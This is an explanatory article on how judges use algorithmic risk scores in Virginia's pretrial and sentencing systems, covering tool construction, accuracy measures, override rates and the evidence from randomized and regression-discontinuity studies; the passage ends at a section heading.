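# How judges use algorithmic risk scores: selective following, the Virginia experience and the limits of human oversight

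## What a risk score is and how it reaches a judge

A risk score is a number that ranks criminal defendants by their chance of a bad outcome, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Many courts in the United States give these scores to judges, who decide for themselves what to do with the defendant. Most scores come from short checklists, on which an officer adds up points for items such as pending charges and past convictions. Researchers study the scores because they are a well-documented case of a *human in the loop*, where a tool advises and a person makes the final decision. They can also later check court records to see whether the defendant returned to court or was arrested again.

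### Two decisions with different aims

Soon after an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. No court has convicted the defendant yet, so punishment is not a legitimate aim. The Code of Virginia's *§ 19.2-120. Admission to bail* requires the judicial officer to grant bail unless there is probable cause to believe that the person will not appear, or that his liberty will be an unreasonable danger to himself, his family or household, or the public. The officer must consider many facts, including the weight of the evidence, community ties and past failures to appear, and uses all of them to assess those two risks.

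At sentencing, which follows conviction, the forecast is one concern among several. The Code of Virginia's *Chapter 8. Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission* directs the state's guidelines towards "certainty, consistency, and adequacy of punishment", with regard to the seriousness of the offence, the dangerousness of the offender, deterrence and alternatives to custody. A risk score is relevant only to dangerousness, so a judge can fully believe a high score and still give a 19-year-old a short sentence because the judge considers someone that young less to blame. A bail judge has much less room to reason this way.

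### From past cases to a recommendation

Almost all the tools now in use are weighted checklists (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). Developers take records of past defendants whose outcomes they know, find the facts that correlated with failure, and give each fact points according to the strength of the correlation.

*Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018), prepared for a state working group, describes the steps in building Virginia's pretrial checklist, the VPRAI. For a 2016 revision, analysts used 14,383 cases supervised by pretrial agencies to estimate an odds ratio for each of eight facts. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds of failure multiply when that fact is present. A felony charge for drugs, theft or fraud had an odds ratio of 2.12 and was given three points. A pending charge,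 at 1.44, was given two, and unemployment at arrest, at 1.25, was given one. The maximum score is 14. This arithmetic is crude, but it may be good enough. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which a rule with only two inputs, age and past failures to appear, did nearly as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs.

Cutoffs then sort the totals into levels. These are the levels for the revised VPRAI, with the share of defendants at each level and the share who failed before trial. Failure here means a missed court date, a new arrest or a technical violation of the release conditions.

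| Risk level | Points | Share of defendants | Failed before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | 22% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 3–4 | 23% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 5–6 | 23% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 7–8 | 19% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 9–10 | 10% | 29.3% |
| 6 | 11–14 | 3% | 37.1% |

Risk rises steadily across the levels, and even at level 6 most people did not fail. The data don't determine where one level should end and the next begin. In Virginia, the legislature wanted a quarter of nonviolent offenders diverted from jail and prison, so the state's sentencing commission set its tool's cutoff at around the lowest-scoring 25%.

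A separate policy turns the risk level into a recommendation. In Virginia's pretrial system, that policy is a grid called Praxis, which combines the risk level with the type of charge. A defendant with six points is at level 3, for which the grid recommends release with supervision if the charge is a nonviolent felony and detention if it is a violent felony. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor tool used in dozens of jurisdictions, also separates scores from recommendations. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the PSA's scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework for turning them into recommendations. Virginia is now replacing the VPRAI with the PSA, and according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025), neither the PSA nor the matrix that comes with it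 recommends release or detention.

Imai and colleagues also object to deriving a recommendation from the score. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, but not whether intervening would help. They sort defendants into four groups: those who would avoid a new arrest with or without cash bail, those who would be arrested either way, those for whom cash bail would prevent a new arrest, and those for whom it would cause one. A high score does not distinguish defendants whom bail would help from those for whom it would make no difference. A judge who rejects a recommendation may therefore still agree with the forecast.

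Courts present risk scores to judges in different ways. In the Utah courts that Imai and colleagues studied, judges made the first bail decision from a file, with no hearing, and the PSA report listed the scores, the nine inputs, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac report that at felony sentencing in Virginia, the judge gets a cover sheet with the guideline range and, beneath it, a checkbox marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score is further back in the worksheets. It ranks defendants against each other and comes with no estimate of how many people with that score reoffend.

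An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation in either direction, such as cash bail for someone the policy would release. In the Utah study, a randomized trial, judges saw the PSA for some defendants and not for others. When they saw it, they imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1% of all cases, or about seven in ten of the release recommendations. They released someone against a harsher recommendation in only 5.6% of all cases. Most of this pattern came from the judges' own severity, and seeing the PSA changed it a little, though it resembles *selective following*, in which a judge accepts a tool's advice in some kinds of case and not in others. When judges did not see the PSA, they imposed cash bail where it would have recommended release in 52.7% of cases, and they matched its harsher recommendations about as often as when they saw it.

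### How often a score is wrong

Suppose a court treated levels 5 and 6 in the table above as high risk. It would flag 130 out of 1,000 defendants, and about 40 of those would fail. The other 90 are *false positives*, people flagged as high risk who would not have failed, such as a man held as a flight risk who would have come to every hearing. Among the 870 people the court did not flag, about 111 would fail. These are *false negatives*, such as a woman rated low risk who skips her trial. If the court lowers the threshold to include level 4, false negatives drop to about 70 and false positives rise to about 239. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk assessment in criminal courts, call the choice of threshold a normative matter. A court can use the data to estimate how many false positives it would add for each false negative it avoids, but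 it cannot use the data to determine which error is worse.

The percentage of correct predictions is a poor guide here. About 85% of these defendants did not fail, so a court that flagged nobody would be right about 85% of the time.

Researchers mostly report the *AUC* instead, which does not depend on any one cutoff. It is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who fails above a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; at 0.7, the tool puts seven pairs in ten in the right order. The Virginia levels above work out at roughly 0.67, if a tie counts as half. For pretrial tools in general, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a range of 0.64 to 0.73, taken from *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021). That paper reviewed 11 studies of six tools and described the results as typically "good to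 excellent". The wording is generous for everyday purposes, since a tool at 0.64 puts 36 pairs in 100 in the wrong order. Sentencing tools vary more, from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

AUC measures only ranking. *Calibration* is how closely the stated risk matches what then happens. If a tool puts a group's risk at 10%, about 10 in 100 of them should fail. If every probability from a well-calibrated tool were halved, its AUC would stay the same, but every probability shown to the judge would be too low. Calibration is closer to what a judge needs when deciding about one person, yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report it.

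All of these measures share the problem of *selective labels*, which is that a court learns whether a defendant would have failed only if it releases the defendant. When Virginia first validated the VPRAI, on cases from 2005, 35% of the defendants had stayed in jail until trial, so nobody could check the tool's forecasts for them. Analysts can assume that these defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, but this is risky because the judge may have jailed them for reasons that aren't in the data.

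*Automation bias* means giving a tool's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, as when a judge detains a man because of a high score even though the file shows that one of the convictions counted in it belongs to someone else. *Algorithm aversion* means giving the output less weight than its accuracy warrants, as when a judge sees one low-scoring defendant abscond and ignores the tool from then on. Because both definitions depend on accuracy, we can't tell from the override rate alone whether a judge who overrides half of all recommendations is showing aversion or good sense.

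### Three separate questions

Much of the argument about risk scores runs together questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi pull apart. Their framework starts with an outcome, *Y*, such as a missed court date. The tool forecasts *Y* from recorded facts, *X*, such as age and past convictions. The judge has *X* too, but also things the tool never receives, *U*, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and some plain noise, *ε*, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The judge then makes a decision, *D*, which may also reflect aims that have nothing to do with forecasting. The three questions are:

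- How well does the tool predict? This compares the tool's forecast with *Y*.
- Does the tool beat the judge? This compares the tool's forecast with the judge's, to see which comes closer to *Y*.
- What happens when the judge has the tool? This compares decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it.

A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the next. An AUC of 0.70 shows that a tool predicts better than chance, but judges may do so too, and they can also use *U*. The evidence comparing tools with judges is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which using a machine-learning model to decide pretrial release could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. They also describe a 2025 study of the PSA by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which the tool made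 more errors than judges working alone and was needlessly harsh.

Simulated gains from a risk score assume that the model decides, so even a clear gain would not show that courts should expect better decisions. In a real court, a judge can ignore an accurate forecast, or follow the score when it is wrong and override it when it is right. In the first randomized field trial of a risk score, judges followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not have it.

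A trial that finds no benefit also does not prove that the tool predicts badly, because the judges may have disregarded it. A tool that is less accurate than the judge overall could still improve decisions if it is right in the cases the judge gets wrong.

### Virginia's two tools

Virginia has two risk tools at two stages of a criminal case. They have different users, forecast different events and recommend different things.

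| | Before trial | At felony sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | VPRAI | Nonviolent risk assessment (NVRA) |
| In use | Since 2003 | Statewide since July 2002 |
| Who gets a score | Defendants in jail awaiting a bail decision | People convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies, with no violent record, whom the guidelines would send to jail or prison |
| What it forecasts | A missed court date or new arrest before trial | A new felony conviction within three years of return to the community |
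| What a low score supports | Release, with little or no supervision | An alternative to jail or prison |

(Another sentencing tool, for sex offences, can only raise the top of the recommended range.) The sentencing and pretrial tools started at nearly the same time, so their dates are easy to confuse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi date the sentencing tool to 2003, the year the pretrial tool arrived, but Stevenson and Doleac, who used the sentencing commission's data, give July 1, 2002.

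The mix-up matters because the best-known evidence of Virginia judges departing from a risk score concerns sentencing, not bail. It comes from Stevenson and Doleac, who found that fewer than half of the people whom the nonviolent tool recommended for diversion received it, and that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth is a traditional reason for mercy at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people at the bail stage too, though the law gives them less basis for leniency there. They may well be right, but their data contain no bail decisions.

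## Virginia's pretrial tool, from score to release decision

Virginia built its pretrial tool because its jails were overcrowded. In 1989 a state commission found that half the people in them were awaiting trial or sentencing. It recommended that the state pay for local pretrial services agencies and develop a risk assessment for the magistrates and judges who decide on bail. Localities began receiving state money that year, and the Pretrial Services Act of 1995 gave the agencies a basis in law. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services counted 35 agencies serving 124 of the state's 133 cities and counties.

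The risk assessment took longer. Researchers interviewed people arrested in seven localities between July 1998 and June 1999, checked their records, and followed the 1,971 who were released before trial and whose cases then ended. That work led to the VPRAI, which went into use in 2003. In the report that introduced it, quoted by Rose, the researcher Marie VanNostrand advised that courts could use it to safely release "lower risk" defendants, manage moderate and higher risks with conditions, and detain the "highest risk", meaning people for whom no set of conditions would be enough.

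### From arrest to recommendation

Suppose police in a Virginia city arrest a man named Ray in the spring of 2014 and find cocaine in his jacket. Ray is invented, but the steps and point values are real. The police take him to a magistrate, who makes the first decision on bail. The magistrate could release him on his own recognizance, which is a promise to return to court, or on an unsecured bond, which he would owe only if he didn't return. Instead the magistrate sets a secured bond of $2,500, which Ray must cover with cash, property or a bail bondsman before he can leave. He can't, so he goes to jail.

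Officers normally complete the VPRAI after this point, in time for the first appearance before a judge. The magistrate has already released many of the easy cases by then, so the people they assess are not typical of everyone arrested. *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance, 2015) studied 32,760 defendants in 2013–14. Of these, 32% were at the highest of the tool's five risk levels and only 9% at the lowest.

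A pretrial officer from the local agency now investigates Ray. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (2021), written for the later version of the tool, describes an investigation as an interview plus a check of criminal and driving records. A defendant may decline the interview, and the judge may then get only a summary of past convictions. Ray agrees to talk. He has one conviction, for shoplifting, and has had treatment for cocaine use. He moved to his present flat four months ago and has driven the same delivery van for three years.

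The table shows how he scores on the version in use in 2014 and on the version that followed the 2016 revision.

| Factor | Points in 2014 | Ray | Points after 2016 | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1 for any felony | 1 | 3 for felony drugs, theft or fraud | 3 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Past conviction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
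| Two or more violent convictions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Less than a year at current address | 1 | 1 | Not counted | – |
| Work (caregivers exempt) | 1 for a gap in the past two years | 0 | 1 if unemployed at arrest | 0 |
| History of drug abuse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| On probation, parole or similar supervision at arrest | Not counted | – | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **4** | **14** | **7** |

Most of the answers are in the records or easy to check, but officers have to judge whether a defendant abuses drugs, so two careful officers could give the same person different scores. Under the manual, officers look for "persistent and chronic" use and don't need a clinical diagnosis. Any one of the listed signs, such as past treatment or more than one drug conviction, can be enough.

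Ray's 4 points made him an "above average" risk in 2014. The levels were low (0–1 points), below average (2), average (3), above average (4) and high (5–9). The officer then consulted Praxis, a grid that at that time had a row for each level and a column for each of eight kinds of charge. If a defendant faced several charges, a fixed order of priority, with violence first, decided the column. For a drug charge at the above-average level, the grid's recommendation was release on recognizance or an unsecured bond, with the closest of three levels of supervision. Ray would get a reminder before every court date and would have to meet an officer every week.

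If Ray had been out of work the previous winter, one more point would have raised his score to 5 and changed the recommendation, because the grid did not recommend release for a drug charge at the high level. That level covered scores from 5 to 9, so a few months' gap in employment could put a man in the same row as someone with nearly every risk factor on the list.

The columns of the grid reflect more than the chance of failure. Danner and colleagues found that 23.0% of supervised defendants with drug charges failed before trial, against 9.1% of those with violent charges. Praxis was nevertheless strictest about violence. It stopped recommending release at the average risk level for violent and firearm charges, but only at the high level for drug charges. Part of the difference in failure rates may arise because judges release only the safest-looking people accused of violence. Failures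 also differ in seriousness. The most common kind in these data was a technical violation, and a court may reasonably worry more about a small chance of another assault than about a larger chance of a broken release condition.

The officer can accept the Praxis grid's recommendation or enter a different one, then advises the judge in a report. Either the officer or the judge can therefore override a recommendation to release Ray. The *Pretrial Services Act* in the Code of Virginia requires the court to keep the officer's report under seal, though defence counsel can ask for a copy. Suppose Ray's officer follows the grid and recommends release with supervision, but the judge leaves the $2,500 bond in place. That was the usual result in 2013–14, when judges rejected about seven in ten of the officers' release recommendations.

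### What the 2016 revision changed

The revision corrected some odd weights. Under the old scoring, two or more missed court dates earned two points, more than any other factor. In the trial data, that history multiplied the odds of failure by only about 1.16 after Danner and colleagues controlled for the other seven factors. A felony charge almost doubled the odds but earned only one point. The new version gives more weight to a felony charge than to missed court dates, and it counts only felonies involving drugs, theft or fraud. It also drops the question about length of residence and adds one about whether the defendant was already under supervision. Its six levels separate high scores that the old version grouped together.

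Ray's 7 points put him at level 4 of the new tool. A winter out of work no longer matters as long as he has a job when the police arrest him. The revised Praxis that Rose reproduces has five charge columns instead of eight. For a nonviolent felony, it recommends release with a meeting every two weeks at level 4, and detention only at level 6, which starts at 11 points.

In the new grid, every cell that recommends detention also includes a level of supervision for the officer to use if the judge overrides the recommendation and releases the defendant.

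### The 2013–14 trial

Before Praxis, officers had a score but no rules for turning it into a recommendation, and many agencies supervised every released defendant the same way. Danner and colleagues tested whether Praxis changed what officers recommended and what judges did. They randomly assigned Virginia's 29 pretrial agencies to four groups. One group carried on as before, and another received training and support in using Praxis. A third was trained in STEPS, a set of techniques for supervising defendants after release, and the fourth received both kinds of training. The trial ran for a year from July 2013, and the researchers followed cases until December 2014.

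STEPS has little to do with the decision to release, so the main comparison pools the two groups with Praxis and sets them against the two without it. "Release" here means recognizance or an unsecured bond at the first appearance. A secured bond does not count as release, even if the defendant's family pays it the same day.

| | Praxis areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Officers recommended release | 4,560 of 12,120 (37.6%) | 4,940 of 20,640 (23.9%) |
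| Judges released | 1,610 of 11,067 (14.5%) | 1,374 of 15,375 (8.9%) |

Trained officers' recommendations followed the Praxis grid's in 8,278 (79.9%) of the 10,358 cases in which the researchers could compare the two. In nearly all the other cases the officers were stricter, recommending a secured bond or no bond in 1,993 cases where the grid recommended release. In the remaining 87, they recommended release when the grid did not.

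The 79.9% agreement rate overstates how willing officers were to follow release recommendations, because it includes cases in which the grid did not recommend release and the officer agreed. The published totals show that trained officers recommended release at most 4,560 times in these cases. Subtracting the 87 times they did so against the grid's recommendation, and adding the 1,993 release recommendations they rejected, means the grid recommended release at most 6,466 times. Officers therefore rejected at least 31% of its release recommendations. By the same arithmetic, they overrode at most about 2% of its recommendations against release.

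Judges departed from the officers' recommendations in the same direction, and much more often. Danner and colleagues have judges' decisions for 26,442 defendants across all four groups. They report that judges refused release in 5,529 cases where the officer recommended it, and granted release in 695 where the officer did not. The other two cells of this table follow from the totals.

| | Judge released | Judge did not release |
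|---|---|---|
| Officer recommended release | 2,289 | 5,529 |
| Officer did not recommend release | 695 | 17,929 |

Judges refused 5,529 of 7,818 release recommendations, or 70.7%. When the officer recommended a secured bond or no bond, judges released the defendant in only 3.7% of cases. Officers and judges agreed 76.5% of the time, but this doesn't show a high level of trust, because nearly nine in ten of those agreements were not to release.

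Few of the grid's release recommendations can have led to release at the first appearance. Out of every 100, officers would pass on at most 69, and if judges granted those at the statewide rate, about 20 defendants would be released.

The refusal rate is close to the one in the Utah trial, and judges accepted advice against release far more readily than advice in favour of it, which fits the definition of selective following. But a judge who releases almost nobody at the first appearance will produce the same pattern without reading any recommendations. The table of agreements and refusals therefore can't show whether a judge considered the advice and rejected it or simply ignored it. Only comparing areas with and without Praxis can show whether the advice had any effect.

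Praxis had a much larger effect on how closely officers chose to supervise people after release, a decision they could make themselves. Trained officers chose the grid's level of supervision 84% of the time. Officers without the training, who didn't have the grid, chose the same level 36% of the time. They put about seven in ten people on the middle of the three levels, largely regardless of what the grid would have set. They gave the lightest level to only 6.5% of the defendants the grid would have assigned to it, and the closest level to 32% of those the grid would have assigned to that level.

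Failures among supervised defendants did not rise with the extra releases. After controlling for risk level and charge, the odds of a missed court date were about 21% lower in Praxis areas and the odds of a new arrest about 20% lower, while technical violations hardly differed. These figures exclude defendants released without supervision, some of whom Praxis may have helped to release. STEPS training on its own had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes.

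### What "1.9 times" and "8.8 times" mean

Two figures from the trial have been repeated more widely than the others. Danner and colleagues write that judges released defendants 1.9 times more often in Praxis areas, and that judges were 8.8 times more likely to release someone when the officer recommended it. Rose repeated the first figure in 2018 to a working group on the state's pretrial services. Both figures are odds ratios, so they don't mean that release was 1.9 times as frequent or 8.8 times as likely.

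The odds of release are the number of people released divided by the number not released. They were 0.170 in Praxis areas (1,610 divided by 9,457) and 0.098 in the other areas (1,374 divided by 14,001). The odds were therefore 1.73 times as high in Praxis areas, or 1.89 times as high after the researchers controlled for risk level, charge, race, sex and age. Most readers will take "more often" to refer to the release rate, which was 1.63 times as high. Judges in Praxis areas released about 56 more people out of every 1,000. That is a worthwhile effect for a training programme, though more than 850 of every 1,000 people in those areas were still not released at the first appearance.

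Judges released 29.3% of the people whom officers recommended for release and 3.7% of the rest, a ratio of nearly 8, so the odds ratio of 8.8 overstates the difference only slightly. But officers did not assign their recommendations at random. The officer and the judge looked at the same charge and criminal record, and both would see, for example, that a defendant had a steady job and a clean record apart from one old conviction. They would often reach the same view of him even if the judge never read the recommendation. The researchers controlled for risk level and broad charge category, but a case file contains much more than that. They call the 8.8 evidence that officers' recommendations influence judges, though it is at least as much evidence that officers and judges think alike.

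The 1.9 is more reliable because it comes from random assignment. But the researchers assigned only 29 agencies, so one busy court with a strict judge could lower the release rate for the whole comparison group. The regressions adjust for differences between defendants but not between courts. The trial's figures show how much groups of agencies can vary. Officers who received only the Praxis training followed the grid 85.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% for those who also received STEPS training. Nothing about STEPS gave officers a reason to reject the grid more often, so much of that gap may be due to differences between agencies.

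The data on judges are also incomplete, covering only 26,442 cases, compared with 32,760 for officers. Data are missing for 26% of cases in the comparison areas but 9% in the Praxis areas. This probably doesn't account for the whole difference in release rates. If judges released the missing Praxis defendants at the same rate as the recorded ones, they would have to have released about 31% of the missing comparison defendants for the difference to disappear, and they released only 8.9% of the recorded ones. But the true difference could be noticeably smaller or larger than 5.6 points.

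Even if Praxis training did lead judges to release more people, the officers' recommendations may not have been the reason. The training also included sessions for "justice system stakeholders", and some judges may have changed their practice because of those. Two results suggest this. When Danner and colleagues controlled for the officer's recommendation, the odds of release were still 1.36 times as high in Praxis areas. Officers there also recommended release 13.7 percentage points more often, and releases rose by 5.6 points, or about four extra releases for every ten extra recommendations. Judges overall granted only three in ten, so for the recommendations alone to explain the increase, judges would have had to follow the extra ones unusually often.

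The researchers also had a stake in the answer. VanNostrand wrote the report that launched the VPRAI and co-wrote the 2011 report that proposed Praxis. Luminosity, the firm VanNostrand belonged to, developed the guidelines with the state and published the trial. This is no reason to doubt the counts, which add up, but it makes the tables worth reading before the summary, which omits the 5,529 release recommendations that were refused.

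Judges' release decisions have changed since the trial. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services reports that, among people whom courts placed under pretrial supervision, the share on recognizance or an unsecured bond rose from 34% in the 2017 fiscal year to 60% in 2025. No trial has measured how much of that rise is due to Praxis.

### From the VPRAI to the PSA

Virginia is replacing both the VPRAI and Praxis with the PSA and a matrix of release conditions. The department began the project in the summer of 2022, and by April 2024 three pilot sites had switched: Prince William County, the city of Richmond, and the Staunton, Augusta and Waynesboro area. Five more agencies, including those for Norfolk and Henrico County, had joined the project by September 2025 and were due to start using the tool in the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years. The department expects to use it statewide by the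 end of 2028.

The VPRAI produces one risk level for pretrial failure of any kind, while the PSA has a six-point scale for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. A judge using the PSA can therefore distinguish a defendant who is likely to forget a court date, and might need only a text reminder, from one who is likely to be arrested again.

An officer can also score the PSA without an interview, which makes it practical to assess everyone. The three pilot sites had not managed that with the VPRAI, but in the 2025 fiscal year each assessed nearly 100% of eligible defendants in time for the first appearance. The drawback is that Ray's job, his address and his treatment for cocaine use no longer count towards the score.

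Until this year, Virginia law required pretrial officers to "investigate and interview" defendants in jail. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026), approved on April 8, instead requires them to investigate and "conduct a risk assessment", and lists the interview as an optional service for when resources permit. The act does not name the PSA, but it removes an interview requirement that the PSA makes unnecessary.

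Agencies that have yet to switch from the VPRAI no longer have to interview anyone, but the tool includes questions about employment and drug use, and a criminal record is a poor guide to either. Judges must still consider a defendant's ties to the community under Virginia's bail statute, and without an interview they may learn about those ties only from defence counsel, or not at all.

A bigger change is that the new system drops Praxis's recommendation to release or detain. The judge first decides whether to release the defendant, and the matrix then suggests conditions, such as a level of supervision. The Code of Virginia still requires officers to present a report "with recommendations", so judges will continue to receive advice, but officers will no longer have a grid on which to base advice to release or detain.

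Because the matrix will contain no recommendations to release defendants, a judge in Richmond who detains someone with the lowest possible scores will not be overriding a recommendation in it. Researchers will be unable to calculate a figure like the 70.7% from such cases and will have to compare judges' decisions directly with the scores.

### Release rates and scores that judges never saw

Virginia already has the data for that kind of comparison. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2025) combines court, jail and police records for every adult who received a bail decision from a magistrate or judge on a new charge that could lead to jail. In 2023 there were 72,439 such people. But the commission calculated their PSA scores afterwards from the records. The pilots had not yet begun when these people were arrested, so the judges and magistrates who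 first decided their bail had no PSA scores to follow or reject.

| PSA score | Released, by court-appearance score | Charged with missing court | Released, by new-arrest score | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 10.7% | 92.7% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 12.6% | 93.4% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 17.6% | 85.3% | 23.4% |
| 4 | 75.3% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 29.1% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 32.9% | 73.8% | 30.2% |
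| 6 | 59.3% | 40.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |

(The failure rates cover only the people who were released.)

Of these defendants, 87.2% got out at some point before their cases ended. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 11.3% whom judges released in the 2013–14 trial, because the trial counted only people who were still in jail at their first appearance, and only release without money up front. The commission's figure also includes everyone whom a magistrate released straight away and everyone who later paid a secured bond. Of the people who got out in 2023, 83.2% did so within three days. If a judge rejects a release recommendation, someone like Ray may spend two or three more nights in jail and pay a bondsman's fee, while others stay in jail until trial.

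Release rates fall almost steadily as PSA scores rise, even though the judges had not seen the scores. The obvious explanation is that judges and the PSA both rely on the criminal record. If Virginia's judges release fewer people with high scores in the future, that alone won't show that they follow the PSA, because they already did so without seeing the scores. The same caution applies to the 8.8 from the trial.

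Release decisions also match the scores only loosely. About 2,300 people with the lowest score for missing court stayed in jail until their cases ended, compared with about 700 people with one of the two highest scores. Far more people score at the bottom of the scale, and a judge may detain someone for reasons unrelated to missing court, such as a threat to a witness. Still, the detained people with the lowest score are the group for whom a low score could make a difference if judges were willing to act on it.

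The scores are approximate because the commission could not get criminal records from other states in time for the 2023 group. It did get them for the 2022 group, and about 30% of those defendants had a record in another state. Some people with a long record in Maryland or North Carolina therefore look like first offenders in this table. The outcome measures are also incomplete, since a missed hearing counts only if it led to a charge, and a new arrest counts only if it happened in Virginia.

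These defendants also don't closely resemble those in the pilot courts, where officers score people who are still in jail. Only 0.7% of the statewide group had the highest score for missing court, compared with 4% in Richmond, 6% in the Staunton area and 12% in Prince William County at the pilot sites in the 2025 fiscal year.

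## Virginia's sentencing tool and what it changed

Virginia's sentencing tool, the NVRA, began as a way to make room for longer sentences. In 1994 the state abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their terms and raised the penalties for violent crime. The prisons would not have enough space unless other people were kept out, and *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, describes fears of a fiscal "collapse" of the system. The legislature therefore decided, before anyone had measured the risk, that a quarter of nonviolent offenders should count as low risk and be diverted from prison. It gave a new body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, the job of selecting them with a risk assessment.

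### What the tool scores and what the judge sees

The commission drew a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders who had either avoided custody or recently left it, and looked for factors associated with a new felony conviction within three years. Six of the state's judicial circuits tried an early version of the tool before a revised one went statewide in 2002. The statewide version scored offenders on the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, past felony convictions and past incarceration as an adult.

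The tool gave heavy weight to youth. According to Stevenson and Doleac, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more past incarcerations added nine. On those two items alone, a 25-year-old who had never been jailed scored as a higher risk than a 50-year-old who had been jailed five times. A 2013 revision dropped the socioeconomic items, such as employment, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed sentences, racial gaps or reoffending.

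Someone like Ray, the man with cocaine in his jacket, could get a score after a conviction unless he had sold a large quantity of cocaine or faced a mandatory term. If the guidelines recommend prison, meaning more than 12 months, diversion is either probation or a shorter stay in jail. If they recommend jail, diversion is a sentence without custody.

A low score puts a tick in the "alternative punishment" box on the judge's cover sheet. The tick widens the guidelines to include diversion but leaves the ordinary range in place. Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who sentences outside them must explain why in writing. A judge can therefore ignore the tick and impose the usual prison term without explanation, but must normally give written reasons for diverting a defendant without one.

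Judges also don't decide most of these sentences alone. Juries set the sentence in about 2% of felony convictions, and another 10% or so follow a trial before a judge. The rest are guilty pleas. In many of those, the prosecutor and the defence have agreed on a specific sentence, and a judge who rejects the deal has to pass the case to a colleague. Probation officers or prosecutors fill in the worksheets, so the score can be available while the two sides bargain. About 30% of the defendants who looked eligible never got a score. Commission staff told Stevenson and Doleac that this was more likely when a plea deal had fixed the sentence. So when a defendant with a tick goes to prison, the prosecutor may have been the one who disregarded the tick.

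### Either side of the cutoff

Stevenson and Doleac studied whether the tick changed anything. They released their results as a working paper in 2019 and published a revised version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2024. People with a tick have lower scores, and judges would treat many of them more gently anyway, so comparing people with and without a tick would not have answered the question.

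Stevenson and Doleac used *regression discontinuity*, which compares people whose scores fall just below a cutoff with people just above it. The two groups are much alike, except that only those below the cutoff have a tick. The comparison would fail if officers lowered scores to get ticks for defendants they felt sorry for, but the two groups should then differ in other ways too. Stevenson and Doleac looked for jumps at the cutoff in age, sex, race, offence, recent convictions and the guidelines' recommended sentence, and found none.

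People just under the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the journal version, the difference is about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. Since the two groups were otherwise alike, the likely cause is the tick on the form recommending an alternative to jail or prison.

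This comparison covers only people near the line, and a risk tool should matter most for those far from it. Stevenson and Doleac left out the six circuits that had tried the early version, and the remaining courts had no scores from before July 2002. They therefore estimated defendants' scores from age, sex, offence and criminal record. After the tool arrived, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the lowest fifth. According to the appendix, judges were already giving longer sentences to people with higher predicted scores before they had the tool, and this link became about 30% stronger afterwards.

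However, judges usually did not follow the ticked recommendation. The approximate numbers in this table are calculated from the working paper's diversion rates for 11,541 people with scores.

| | Diverted | Not diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Tick for an alternative | 1,730 (44%) | 2,210 (56%) |
| No tick | 1,220 (16%) | 6,380 (84%) |

About four in ten diversions went to people the tool had not recommended. Judges also agreed with the tool far more often when it did not recommend diversion than when it did, much as pretrial judges in Virginia agreed more often with advice against release. In both settings, a judge who locks up most people regardless of the tool would produce similar figures.

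The 44% also doesn't measure the tool's influence. Many of those defendants, such as a woman with a minor fraud conviction and no prior record, would have avoided custody even without a tick. Near the cutoff, the tick kept about six in every hundred defendants out of jail or prison.

Judges diverted about 26% of the people in the table, which met the legislature's goal of 25%. But in the 2001 fiscal year, before the statewide tool existed, 22% of eligible defendants already avoided jail and prison entirely, and others probably got jail instead of prison. To find out whether the tool increased diversion, Stevenson and Doleac had to compare sentences before and after it was introduced.

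### No net fall in incarceration or reoffending

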